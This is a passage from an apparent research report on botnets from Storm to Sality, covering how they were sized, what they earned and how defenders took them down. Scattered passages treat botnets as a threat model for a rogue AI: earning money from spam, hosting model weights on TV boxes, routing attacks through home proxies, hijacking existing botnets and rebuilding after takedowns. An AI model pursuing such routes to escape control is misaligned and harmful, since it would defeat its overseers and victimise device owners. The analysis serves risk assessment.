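Storm appeared in January 2007, in emails with headlines such as "230 dead as storm batters Europe". It could not spread by itself, although people called it a worm. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) explains that it relied on people opening an attachment or following a link to a website that attacked their browser.

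Storm's first version used Overnet, a file-sharing network that also had ordinary users. Each member of Overnet has a random 128-bit number. A member with something to share computes a key for it, also a 128-bit number, and leaves the details with members whose numbers are close to that key. The distance between two numbers a and b is a XOR b, which has a 1 in every position where their bits differ. For example, 1011 and 0111 differ in their first two bits, so the distance is 1100, or 12. To look up a key, a member asks the members it knows that are closest to the key for the addresses of closer ones, then asks those in turn, and stops when it finds no closer members.

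Storm's bots used this system as a noticeboard. Each bot combined the date with a random number from 0 to 31 to generate one of 32 possible keys for that day, then looked up the key. The entry led it to a proxy, an infected PC that could be reached from the internet. The proxy passed the bot's requests to one of a few master servers, which the operators probably managed directly. Enright, Voelker and colleagues point out in *Storm* that the peer-to-peer network only helped bots find proxies and carried no orders.

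By the middle of 2007, Storm had central master servers, though they were well hidden. This was a change from its early days, when a security researcher said in InternetNews' *Storm Worm Gathers Strength on The Internet* that Storm had no central infrastructure and that defenders would have to shut down every machine. The peer-to-peer part was also vulnerable, because Overnet did not check who published an entry. Holz and colleagues flooded one of Storm's keys with false entries, and within minutes the real ones almost disappeared from normal search results. They came back when the researchers stopped. A search that asked every member of the network still found the real entries, so the operators might have defeated the attack by changing how their bots searched.

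In October 2007 Storm's operators moved new bots to a separate network that encrypted its messages. This left the older bots stranded on the old network, where nearly 5,000 were still online months later. The operators also attacked people who studied the botnet. Anyone who visited Storm's download pages too often could set off an automatic traffic flood, and one such flood knocked part of the University of California, San Diego, off the internet.

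### The claim of 50 million machines

*Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* (Gaudin, 2007) reports the largest estimate, from Matt Sergeant of the email security company MessageLabs, who suspected that the botnet could have as many as 50 million computers. MessageLabs saw about two million computers sending Storm's spam on a given day, but the volume occasionally jumped to between five and ten times its usual level. Sergeant took this to mean that the botnet normally ran at about 10% of capacity.

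If two million machines were 10% of the botnet's capacity, the whole botnet would have 20 million machines, not 50 million. The jumps in volume are also weak evidence for idle machines, because the operators could have told the same machines to send more. A senior manager at Postini, another security company, put the botnet at one to two million machines in the same article. But the 50 million figure spread, and a month later Schneier (2007) repeated estimates from 1 million to 50 million in *Gathering "Storm" Superworm Poses Grave Threat to PC Nets*.

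Brandon Enright, a network security analyst at UC San Diego, wrote a program that crawled Storm's network by asking each member for the addresses of others. *Storm Worm Now Just a Squall* (McMillan, 2007) reports that Enright found about 1.5 million infected PCs in July 2007, of which about 200,000 were reachable at any given time. By October, the total had fallen to 160,000, with 20,000 reachable. Enright guessed that Storm had infected 15 million PCs since January, so even his cumulative figure was less than a third of 50 million.

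He attributed the decline to better antivirus software and to Microsoft, which on 11 September added Storm to the removal tool included with Windows. Infections fell by another 20% overnight. This was much faster than the later clean-up of Conficker, which switched off Windows updates on the machines it infected.

Holz and colleagues could crawl the whole network in 20 to 40 seconds, which left bots little time to change their addresses during a count. Between December 2007 and early February 2008, they found 5,000 to 40,000 bots online at once in the new encrypted network. They were less certain about the old network because ordinary file sharers also used it. It had 45,000 to 80,000 members online, of which at least 5,000 to 6,000 were infected with Storm. These measurements came after the decline, so they do not directly disprove the claim of 50 million for September 2007. Enright's July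 count is closer in time, and 50 million is 250 times the number of machines he could reach at once.

Counting the same network over a longer period gave much larger numbers. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* reports that a simple count over a typical day in early 2008 would have found more than 900,000 member numbers or 300,000 internet addresses, although the botnet probably had fewer than 40,000 active machines.

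The comparison of Storm to a supercomputer is partly defensible. In *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, Gutmann (2007) assumed that Storm had one to ten million PCs with about a gigabyte of memory each, and compared it with BlueGene/L, then the top-ranked supercomputer, which had about 131,000 processor cores and 32 terabytes of memory. With 200,000 PCs, Storm would still have had more processors and more memory (about 200 terabytes), but by October 2007 it would have had less of both.

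But those 200 terabytes were spread across computers with one gigabyte each, connected by home internet lines. Weimer (2007) replied under the same title that it was fairer to compare Storm with grids, which are loosely connected computers working on separate parts of a job, and Gutmann agreed. Storm's combined machines would have been useful for guessing passwords, but no bot could have held a program that needed even two gigabytes of memory.

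### What Storm's spam earned

An IBM researcher claimed that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, tested such claims by joining the botnet. They ran eight Storm bots as proxies, which relayed instructions to other bots, and changed some of the instructions so that the spam, otherwise unchanged, linked to the researchers' websites. One site was a copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

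Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the bots tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages through this system. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million, and many of those went into spam folders. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for "male-enhancement" products.

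The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's bots. Scaling up gives about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. A full year at the higher rate would have brought in about $3.5 million. There were so few sales that the $7,000 could easily have been $5,000 or $10,000 by chance alone. The estimates also leave out repeat customers and Storm's other spam, but they are still far below millions of dollars a day.

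The operators probably kept only part of this revenue. Spammers usually advertised for pharmacies that paid them a commission, and Kanich and colleagues assume an even split, which would leave the operators about $1.75 million a year. Hiring a botnet at the reported market price, a little under $80 per million messages, would have cost a spammer more than $25,000 for those 28 sales, so Storm's operators probably sent the pharmacy spam for themselves rather than for a paying client. The pharmacy campaign also used almost the same mix of email addresses as the campaigns that spread Storm itself, which only the operators had reason to run.

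At $7,000 a day and just under 40,000 bots online, each bot brought in roughly 18 cents a day before costs. An AI running a similar botnet would have earned a few million dollars a year from this kind of spam to spend on renting computers.

### Why spammers needed so many machines

Storm's operators needed PCs mainly for their internet addresses. Many mail providers refuse messages from addresses on shared blacklists, so a spammer who used only a few servers would soon be unable to deliver anything. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 bots against one of these lists and found 81% of them on it at some point. Most of these were already listed before they received the orders the researchers saw, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Blacklisted bots generally delivered less of their mail, so a fresh address was valuable even on a slow computer.

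Sending spam put little load on an infected PC. The bot received a message template, a list of recipients and lists of words to insert, and produced a slightly different message for each recipient. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) reported that one PC infected with Rustock sent 7,500 emails in 45 minutes, or just under three a second. If each email was 10 kilobytes, the PC was uploading about 28 kilobytes a second, which many home connections could handle at the time. Filling in a template three times a second uses a negligible share of a processor's capacity. Like Conficker, these botnets are therefore weak evidence of how long a heavy load would go unnoticed.

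### McColo and the return of Srizbi

In 2008 three of the largest spam botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, had command servers at a single hosting company, McColo of San Jose, California. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs spent months collecting evidence about the company and took it to the two larger providers that connected it to the internet. The providers cut McColo off on 11 November. The PCs stayed infected but no longer received instructions on what to send.

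Spam fell within hours of the shutdown. IronPort, an email filtering company, had counted an average of 190 billion spam messages a day in October. It counted 112 billion that day, a drop of 41%, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*. Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60%, and the security company Marshal8e6 reported as much as 70%.

Other reports of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the lowest figures came from mail systems that counted spam only after blacklists had removed much of it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), a study of one internet provider's mail, supports this explanation. On some days before the shutdown, the provider discarded 900,000 emails because they were addressed to accounts that did not exist. Afterwards it discarded about 50,000 a day. Much of the spam that disappeared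 was therefore mail that nobody would have read.

The operators soon began to recover. McColo got back online through another carrier, Telia, and its bots sent spam again for a few hours until Telia disconnected it. Srizbi, which reportedly had more than 500,000 machines and sent up to 40% of the world's spam, had a more lasting way to recover. Bots that could not reach their command servers turned to back-up domains produced by a domain generation algorithm.

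The security company FireEye worked out the algorithm and registered the domains before the operators could. It had to keep buying new ones, and after about two weeks it decided it could no longer afford them. The operators then registered some themselves. On 25 November the bots reconnected to new command servers, most of them in Estonia, and began to receive a new version of the malware (Keizer, 2008, *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*; iTnews, *Spam levels to rise as Srizbi botnet returns*). The Register (2008) reported that about 100,000 infected machines could reach the new servers over about 13 hours.

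Total spam took longer to recover. On 8 December, IronPort counted 94.6 billion messages, half the October average, according to Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008). Early in 2009, Google reported that spam had risen by 156% since the shutdown, according to Duncan's *Spam Levels Rising After McColo Shutdown*. If spam initially fell by 60%, a 156% rise from the low point would have returned it to its original level within a few months.

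Old botnets were responsible for only part of the recovery. Sophos, a security company, observed that botnets with no servers at McColo suddenly sent much more spam. Many spammers rented botnets instead of owning them, so they switched to another one. New botnets also grew, including Waledac, which MessageLabs believed to be the next generation of Storm. Kelihos later followed Waledac.

### Why Rustock did not come back

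Rustock survived the loss of McColo and became the world's most active spam botnet. By 2011 its operators had spread more than 100 command servers over several hosting companies, so cutting off one company would no longer have been enough. Nearly all the servers were in the United States. Those that FireEye tracked had lasted 251 days on average, according to Krebs on Security (2011). One hosting company had 16 of the servers. Its technology chief said he had never heard of Rustock, though two organisations that track botnets said they had sent the company several reports about its network.

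Microsoft filed a civil suit against Rustock's unknown operators, partly because their spam misused its trademarks. Its lawyers relied on the Lanham Act, a US trademark law previously used mostly against counterfeit handbags and DVDs. The law lets a court order a seizure without notice and hold a hearing some days later. On 16 March 2011, Microsoft employees and US marshals went to five hosting companies in seven cities and took servers and hard drives. Dutch police helped dismantle servers outside the United States. Rustock had regularly accounted for 80% of all spam during its bursts, and its spam fell almost to zero that afternoon.

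Microsoft estimated that Rustock had about a million infected PCs, though probably not all of them were sending spam at once. The company put the botnet's highest output at 30 billion emails a day. About 125,000 PCs could have sent that many by running around the clock at the rate of the one PC Microsoft had watched. This is a rough estimate, since other bots may have been slower or faster.

The seizure worked partly because of how Rustock's bots found their operators. They contacted fixed internet addresses written into the malware, which internet providers helped Microsoft block. The bots could also fall back on domain names, as Srizbi's had. This time the court gave Microsoft control of more than 1,500 of them, and it bought others that the bots might try later. China's computer emergency team blocked the registration of further names in China. Microsoft also called buying domains "very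 expensive", but it had more money than FireEye and asked domain registries for help to avoid having to keep buying them.

Surprise also mattered. Threatpost's *Rustock* emphasizes that the hosting companies had no warning, so the operators had no chance to move to other servers. When providers cut McColo's connection, the operators' back-up routes were still open. The defenders against Rustock closed the main and back-up routes together, so the operators could not send their bots a new address.

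The infected PCs still needed cleaning. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (2011) reports that their number had fallen by almost half by early July 2011. Conficker took about 18 months after its peak to fall that far in a typical country. One likely reason is that Conficker could keep infecting machines without its operators, whereas Rustock's operators had recruited machines through infected websites and email attachments.

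## Mirai and the botnets of cameras, routers and TV boxes

In August 2016 a botnet named Mirai began to spread among security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. These devices are small computers that stay on day and night, and few owners update or check them. By the end of November, Mirai was running on about 600,000 devices at once. Later botnets have taken over millions more, many of them Android TV boxes, and some of those boxes already contained malware when their owners bought them.

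### How default passwords let Mirai spread

Manufacturers had sold many of these devices with the same username and password on every unit and with remote login open to the internet. Each Mirai bot contacted random internet addresses until it reached a login prompt, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the bot reported the device to a server. A separate program then logged in, checked the device's processor type and installed the matching version of the malware. The new bot shut down remote login, killed any competing malware and began searching for more devices.

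The fullest account of the botnet is *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), which covers July 2016 to February 2017. Its main data came from 4.7 million internet addresses set aside for monitoring, where most traffic comes from programs trying addresses at random. Mirai's search messages were easy to identify because a field that normally holds a random number always held the message's destination address. The researchers recorded 116.2 billion messages with this match, when they would have expected about 86 by chance. They set up decoy devices to collect copies of the malware and ran a program that posed as a bot to record the operators' attack orders.

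The messages came from 55.4 million addresses, but devices change addresses, so this total overstates the botnet's size. Antonakakis and colleagues instead counted the addresses that were searching at the start of each hour. Mirai had 834 bots within a minute of starting to spread on 1 August, 11,000 within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 within 20 hours. The count stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

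Mirai's early growth was slow for a worm. The number of bots doubled about every 75 minutes, while Blaster, which infected Windows PCs in 2003, doubled every nine minutes. The researchers suggest that the devices' slow processors and connections, or the time needed to guess passwords, may have held Mirai back.

No single operator held all 600,000 devices. Mirai's author had released the source code two months before the peak, and the hourly count includes every version of the malware. An attack on 25 September, before the release, is a better guide to how many devices one operator could use. Google, which was protecting the target, recorded 158,839 addresses in a one-minute flood, and 96% of them were also seen searching for new devices in Mirai's distinctive way that day.

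### Why restarting a device did not help for long

Once it was running, Mirai deleted its own file to hide itself. It then existed only in the device's memory, so a restart removed it, but the restart also reopened remote login and left the old password in place.

The search data allow a rough estimate of how long a device would have stayed clean after a restart. Over seven months, 116.2 billion messages to 4.7 million addresses average one message per address every 12 minutes. If each message led to ten guesses from the list of 62 username and password pairs, and every pair was equally likely to be correct, a restarted device would have stayed clean for a little over an hour on average. The true figure varied with the size of the botnet, but restarting a camera without changing its password protected it only briefly.

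These restarts hardly hindered Mirai's operators, because the program was small. A device running an AI model would have to download all the model's weights again after a restart, unless it had room to store a copy.

### What followed the release of the source code

Mirai's author posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 sets of command servers that shared no infrastructure. There were probably fewer than 33 operators, because some of the sets attacked the same targets (Bursztein, *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*). The operators competed for the same devices and attacked one another. Mirai floods targeted 47 of the 484 command server addresses in the study.

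Many of the attacks grew out of disputes over online games. The best known, on 21 October 2016, hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. The operators had ordered the same attacks on PlayStation's servers, some of which relied on Dyn, and the researchers think games were the real target.

Other operators worked for pay. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, admitted in court that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor, Lonestar Cell, which suffered 616 attacks. Kaye had also modified Mirai to infect routers through a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage them. This produced the November peak, but the new version was faulty and knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline, when Kaye had wanted to control them silently. As with the Morris worm, a programming error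 exposed an infection that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The police caught Kaye and Mirai's creators. Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, and two others pleaded guilty in the United States. Their code stayed in circulation, and unrelated groups built dozens of variants from it, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. In early 2025, more than eight years after the code's release, floods based on Mirai were still the third most common type of network-level attack that Cloudflare recorded.

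### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru, which researchers first identified in August 2024, was the most powerful of the later botnets. By October 2025 it had spread to at least 700,000 routers, cameras and similar devices, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Its largest attacks reached nearly 30 terabits a second, compared with 0.6 terabits, a record at the time, for Mirai's attack on the journalist Brian Krebs' website in September 2016.

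Most of that increase came from faster home connections. The hosting company OVH reported that about 145,000 devices had sent it one terabit a second in 2016, or 7 megabits each. If all 700,000 of Aisuru's devices took part in its largest flood, each sent about 43 megabits a second. Many of them were on the networks of large American providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. The size of a flood therefore depends heavily on the bots' upload speeds and is a poor guide to their computing power.

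In October 2025 Aisuru's operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could reach devices that earlier botnets could not. A home router mostly protects an insecure TV box from worms that search the internet. But a residential proxy is already inside the home, and a badly configured proxy service lets its customers connect to other devices there. According to Krebs, Kimwolf's operators tunnelled through IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy service, to infect Android devices behind people's firewalls.

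By 2 January 2026, Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks, could see more than two million devices infected with Kimwolf. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that two thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security. Synthient published the weakness that day, which slowed the spread. Many of the larger proxy companies fixed it, but their resellers took much longer, and new botnets copied the method.

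Kimwolf's operators also appear to have broken into another botnet. Krebs on Security reported in January 2026 that they had shared a screenshot that seemed to show the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a China-based botnet that Google says had infected more than ten million Android devices. If the screenshot was genuine, the operators may have gained access to many of those devices without infecting them one by one. A capable AI could also try to take over an existing botnet.

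In February the operators began sending orders through I2P, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to make their command servers harder to seize. The botnet then disrupted I2P for its ordinary users, according to Krebs on Security.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the servers behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rival botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had by then infected more than three million devices in total (Krebs on Security (2026)). That total covers an unstated period, and the botnets competed for many of the same devices, so their operators may never have controlled three million at once.

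### From flooding attacks to proxies

Large floods of traffic attract attention. Aisuru's bots sent so much traffic that other customers of the same internet providers lost speed or service, and some of the providers' own equipment failed. Several of the world's largest providers responded by sharing lists of Aisuru's command servers, which numbered well over a hundred (Krebs on Security (2025)).

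Renting out the devices as proxies attracts less attention and brings in steadier money. In 2025 Aisuru's operators changed their malware to make this easier. Many proxy companies pay app developers a commission to include proxy software in their apps, and a botnet operator can collect the same commission by forcing infected devices to install it. Some sellers may deal with operators more directly. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, compared one seller's proxies with a list of Aisuru's addresses and found they matched one to one.

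Maskify, a seller of Kimwolf proxies, advertised more than six million addresses at 30 cents per gigabyte, according to TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics*. A device that relayed one gigabyte a day would earn 30 cents at that price, shared between the operator and the seller. Each of Storm's PCs brought in about 18 cents a day from pharmacy spam, so the two businesses earn roughly comparable amounts per device if the proxies have enough customers. Some of the demand for proxies now comes from companies that collect web pages in bulk to train AI models.

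Publicly traded companies may also profit from infected devices. In June 2026 three security firms linked NetNut, one of the largest proxy services, to Popa, the botnet of TV boxes that had been relaying traffic for four years. NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on the Nasdaq. Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet and said it reserved the right to sue over such reports.

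On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected with the network, and Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices. Alarum then said it would cooperate with the police and help hold accountable those responsible for any misuse. Poireault (2026) reported in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that technical reviews had found that the apps containing NetNut's software gave owners no clear notice and never asked for their consent.

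Google (2026) said the network had at least two million devices, but that the size of such networks is extremely hard to estimate. In October 2025 Spur, another company that tracks proxies, had listed almost 11 million NetNut addresses. The figures come from different dates, but devices changing addresses could easily account for most of the difference.

NetNut's customers included spies as well as fraudsters. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using what it believed were NetNut's devices. Some used them to hide their location while breaking into other systems. Other attackers used NetNut's access to home networks to infect more devices with variants of Mirai, so one TV box could serve several operators.

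### XCPE and malware in the firmware

The owners of the devices in the XCPE botnet could not have prevented the infection. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a backdoor in more than 1.3 million Android set-top boxes and attributes it, with high confidence, to their manufacturer, Videostrong. Google says the company sold criminals access to the boxes and installed the criminals' software on them. Most of this software turned the boxes into proxies, and some of it faked views of online advertisements. Google and its partners cut off the command servers in late October 2026 and announced this on 2 November.

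TrendAI, a security company that worked on the case, counted 1,472,554 infected devices of 206 models between 3 June and 1 October, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). That total covers four months, so the number online at any one moment was probably lower. Malaysia, Brazil and Iraq had the most infected devices. A few of the devices were karaoke machines, advertising screens or equipment for remote medical care.

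XCPE survived restarts, unlike Mirai. If an owner deleted the backdoor, the box reinstalled it from a protected part of its storage the next time it started (IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026)). The malicious part loaded only after a box was first started, which helped it pass Google's certification tests. The backdoor is still on the boxes, and owners cannot remove it themselves. But Videostrong controlled the boxes through central servers, and lost that control when the servers went down.

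The criminals who bought access had also infected devices in other ways. Google took down their command domains too, and estimates that this cut them off from at least ten million more devices.

### What these devices can run

Mirai's bots had very little computing power. Three quarters of the malware samples that Antonakakis and colleagues collected were built for the three most common types of 32-bit processor. Most bots sent search messages at less than 250 bytes a second, about 6,000 times slower than machines infected with the 2003 worm Slammer. This rate understates what the devices could do, because bots also spent time guessing passwords and carrying out attacks.

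Many of the cameras on Mirai's password list used chips from HiSilicon, a Chinese company. The Hi3518, one of HiSilicon's common camera chips, has a single processor core running at about half a gigahertz, often with only 64 megabytes of memory. TV boxes are far more capable. The table gives typical hardware, and its last column is based on four bits per weight, or half a gigabyte per billion parameters.

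| Device | Typical processor | Typical memory | Largest language model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera or video recorder | One or two ARM cores, 0.4 to 1 GHz | 64 to 512 MB | Under 0.5 billion parameters, often none |
| Home router | One to four MIPS or ARM cores, 0.5 to 1.5 GHz | 64 to 512 MB | Under 0.5 billion parameters, often none |
| Android TV box | Four ARM cores, 1.5 to 2 GHz | 1 to 4 GB | Up to about 4 billion parameters |

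A TV box with two gigabytes of memory has perhaps one gigabyte free once Android is running, enough for a model with one or two billion parameters. It can read roughly five gigabytes a second from memory, so it could generate at most about five tokens a second, and probably fewer because its processor is slow. Even at four bits per weight, the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's replication tests needs 13.5 gigabytes and the 122-billion-parameter one needs 61, so neither fits on any device in the table.

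An operator could try to split the larger model across 61 boxes with a gigabyte free on each. Every token would have to pass through all the boxes in turn. If each step over home internet lines took 40 milliseconds, one token would take about 2.4 seconds and a 500-token answer about 20 minutes, not counting computation time.

Household devices would be more useful to a rogue AI as proxies. An AI running on rented or stolen servers could send its traffic through TV boxes, as NetNut's customers did, so that its attacks seemed to come from ordinary homes.

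## Takedowns and what grows back

A takedown cuts an operator off from the bots, but it usually leaves the malware on the machines and doesn't fix the weaknesses that let it in. The same operator or a rival can therefore often build a new botnet. Kelihos, a spam botnet, was first taken down in September 2011, and a successor appeared within days and grew larger than the original. Other botnets stayed down for months, and a few never came back.

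### What each method needs

Investigators need to find all of a botnet's command servers and seize them at about the same time, often in several countries, because an operator who keeps one working route to the bots can send them the address of a new server. Srizbi came back this way after McColo lost its connection. The surprise seizure of Rustock's servers left its operators with no route to their bots.

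To take a botnet's domains, defenders need a complete list of the names that the bots look up and the cooperation of the companies that register them. A domain generation algorithm makes the list much longer, as it did for Conficker. Cooperation can also fail, as it did when the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a registrar to return domains that defenders had taken (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013, *Beheading Hydras*).

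Nadji and colleagues used a large North American internet provider's records of domain lookups to measure how complete some past takedowns had been. For each takedown, they searched for other domains that had pointed to the same servers in the week before, and kept those that known malware looked up. They divided the median daily lookups of these domains by the median for the domains that defenders had taken. A ratio of 1 or less suggests the defenders missed little.

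The ratio was 0.91 for the first Kelihos takedown and 13.8 for 3322.org, a domain that Microsoft took over in September 2012 to stop the Nitol botnet. In the Nitol takedown, then, most of the lookups linked to malware went to domains that Microsoft had left alone.

The researchers also ran malware from 45 active botnets and made its command servers appear unreachable. In 42 cases the malware had no backup route, so seizing its domains would probably have been enough to take down the botnet. The famous botnets with several backup routes were therefore unusual in 2013, though operators have had time to copy them since.

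Defenders attack a peer-to-peer botnet by corrupting the lists of peers the bots keep. Rossow and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Defenders first add their sinkholes' addresses to as many peer lists as possible. They then remove the entries that point to other bots. Finally, they block any backup route the bots would try after losing contact with their peers.

Some botnets are much harder to disrupt than others. Defenders could replace a Kelihos bot's entire peer list with one message, but they could change at most ten entries per message in the peer-to-peer version of Zeus. Bots behind home routers are harder to reach in any botnet, because defenders have to wait for them to contact a sinkhole or to copy false entries from other bots.

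Defenders can also break every link between the bots without using sinkholes, which leaves the operator no sinkhole to attack. But the defenders then get no record of which machines are infected and cannot adjust the operation later, so Rossow and colleagues recommend this only as a last resort.

Police can arrest the operator only if they know who it is and a country is willing to make the arrest. An arrest leaves the bots infected, so police often combine it with one of the technical methods.

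### Five versions of Kelihos

When Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky redirected the first Kelihos botnet's bots to a sinkhole, the botnet had about 40,000 internet addresses by Kaspersky's estimate. The Register reported that a new version of the malware appeared as early as 28 September 2011, right after the two companies announced their success. Kaspersky acknowledged in *Kelihos/Hlux botnet returns with new techniques* that its method had worked quickly but was not very effective while the operators were still free.

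Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had regained control of the old bots, and said someone was using a slightly changed version of the malware to build a separate botnet. Help Net Security's *The new and improved Kelihos botnet* put this second botnet at about 8,000 machines early on. By March 2012 Kaspersky estimated that it had 110,000 addresses, nearly three times as many as the first botnet.

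On 21 March 2012, Kaspersky and three partners began corrupting the second botnet's peer lists and gave the bots a false list of the servers that handed out work. Kaspersky reported that the operators tried to respond within a few hours by sending out a new version of the malware, but after six days more than 116,000 bots were connecting to the sinkhole. Seifert (2012), in *Kelihos.B/Hlux.B botnet takedown*, gave a total of over 129,000, of which only about 14,000 were online at a time.

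The operators gave up on the second botnet within about a week. According to Sophos (2012), they paid other criminals to install a third version, nearly identical to the second, on new machines. The takedown had therefore deprived them only of infected PCs that they could pay to replace, and they had to make only a few changes to the malware.

By 2017 Kelihos was in its fifth version, which dated from the summer of 2013 and had an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 machines. That April, police in Spain arrested Pyotr Levashov, a Russian. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies him as the main person behind Kelihos and its predecessors, Waledac and Storm. CrowdStrike helped the FBI corrupt the peer lists again, and 50,541 infected machines contacted the sinkhole.

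No sixth version is known. The technical method was much the same as in 2012, so the arrest is the most likely reason the 2017 takedown lasted.

Levashov's individual botnets often lasted only a year or two, but he had tens of thousands of PCs available for much of the decade after Storm appeared in 2007. A rogue AI that lost its machines could try to replace them in the same way, though it would have to copy its weights to the new ones.

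### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, stole banking passwords and installed ransomware called Cryptolocker. Rossow and colleagues warned in 2013 that corrupting its peer lists would disrupt it only temporarily. A bot that could not update itself for seven days tried a set of addresses built into the malware. If these failed, it looked for a new peer list at domains named by a domain generation algorithm, which produced 1,000 names a week. The operators signed their updates cryptographically, so defenders could not send false ones.

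The operation that began on 30 May 2014 therefore had to close three routes at once, as CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes. Defenders pointed the generated domains to a sinkhole and spread a peer list that sent the bots there too. The authorities also disrupted the operators' own servers so that the operators could not respond during the first few hours.

CrowdStrike counted more than two million infected machines. It called this a lower bound because, to exclude researchers' fake bots, it had counted several identifiers at one address as a single machine. But it didn't say over what period it counted them, and the botnet's members changed quickly. In November 2012, Rossow and colleagues saw about 140,000 identifiers in a day, and up to 25,000 new ones could appear daily. The operators may therefore never have had more than a few hundred thousand machines at once.

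US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running the botnet, but they did not have him in custody. In July 2014 criminals released a version that relied on generated domains instead of the peer-to-peer network, and it remained far smaller than the original. Some of the old infections were still turning up in sinkhole records at the end of 2014.

### How defenders cut off Sality

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and gained a peer-to-peer network in 2008. On one day in November 2012, Rossow and colleagues saw about a million addresses across its two separate networks. If each bot kept its address for between a day and a week, they represented roughly 500,000 to 900,000 machines.

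By August 2026 the botnet had only about 15,000 machines left. It had lost more than 95% of them before anyone cut off its operator, presumably because owners cleaned or replaced old PCs faster than the virus could spread. On these figures, it had halved about every two and a half years, more slowly than Conficker.

Sality was harder to attack than Kelihos because its bots rated their peers. Every 40 minutes, a bot checked whether the machines on its peer list were still online. A machine that answered correctly gained reputation, and one that did not respond lost reputation until the bot dropped it. A new entry could replace only a peer with a low reputation. Defenders could build a sinkhole's reputation by answering these checks correctly, but they could not easily displace established peers.

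In 2013 Rossow and colleagues described one way around this. They could send a bot a forged message that seemed to come from an established peer but gave the wrong port number, the part of an address that identifies a program on a machine. The bot then updated its entry for that peer, which made the entry useless. The method worked only on bots that outsiders could contact, and the researchers called Sality's design "extremely resilient".

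Thirteen years later, the operation that CrowdStrike describes also reached the other bots:

1. CrowdStrike began with the "super peers", infected machines that anyone on the internet could contact and that held the network together. It interfered with their regular checks so that their entries for genuine super peers became invalid.
2. It put the addresses of its sinkholes into the emptied lists. The sinkholes answered the bots' checks as real peers would.
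3. Most of the infected machines were behind routers or firewalls, so CrowdStrike waited until they contacted a sinkhole during their own checks. It then removed their remaining peers as well.
4. Authorities in several countries took down the web addresses from which the bots downloaded malware, because many bots still had a list of them.

The last step involved domains in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who had also worked on the 2013 study, called the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out.

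The operator could not repair the protocol because Sality spread by infecting other programs' files. Most botnets can send their bots a new version of the malware, but a new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, leaving the operator with two smaller botnets. Something similar had already happened with version 4, which fixed a serious flaw in how version 3 downloaded files but formed a separate network. In 2012 that network had only about a tenth as many addresses as version 3's. Both versions were still running in 2026.

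The bots also accepted any reachable machine that answered correctly, without checking who ran it. This let the network repair itself for years without a central server, and also let CrowdStrike join it. Sality's long survival is therefore weak evidence that defenders could not have stopped it sooner. Researchers had published part of the method in 2013, and the same effort might have succeeded earlier.

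The machines stayed infected after the takedown. Sality's bots would run only files that its operator had signed, so even defenders who controlled every peer list could not send a program to remove the malware. Anything Sality had already installed also kept running. For the last eight years it had mainly installed EggJagger, which replaces a cryptocurrency address that the PC's owner copies with one of the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000 in that time. It may still be able to redirect payments, because it swaps the addresses on the infected PC itself.

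The virus can also keep spreading through infected files on USB sticks and shared drives. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected machines, is working with internet providers to identify those that remain and alert their owners. The authorities announced no arrests. CrowdStrike believes the operator is in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. The Record noted that an attempt to rebuild is possible.

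### Glassworm's four command channels

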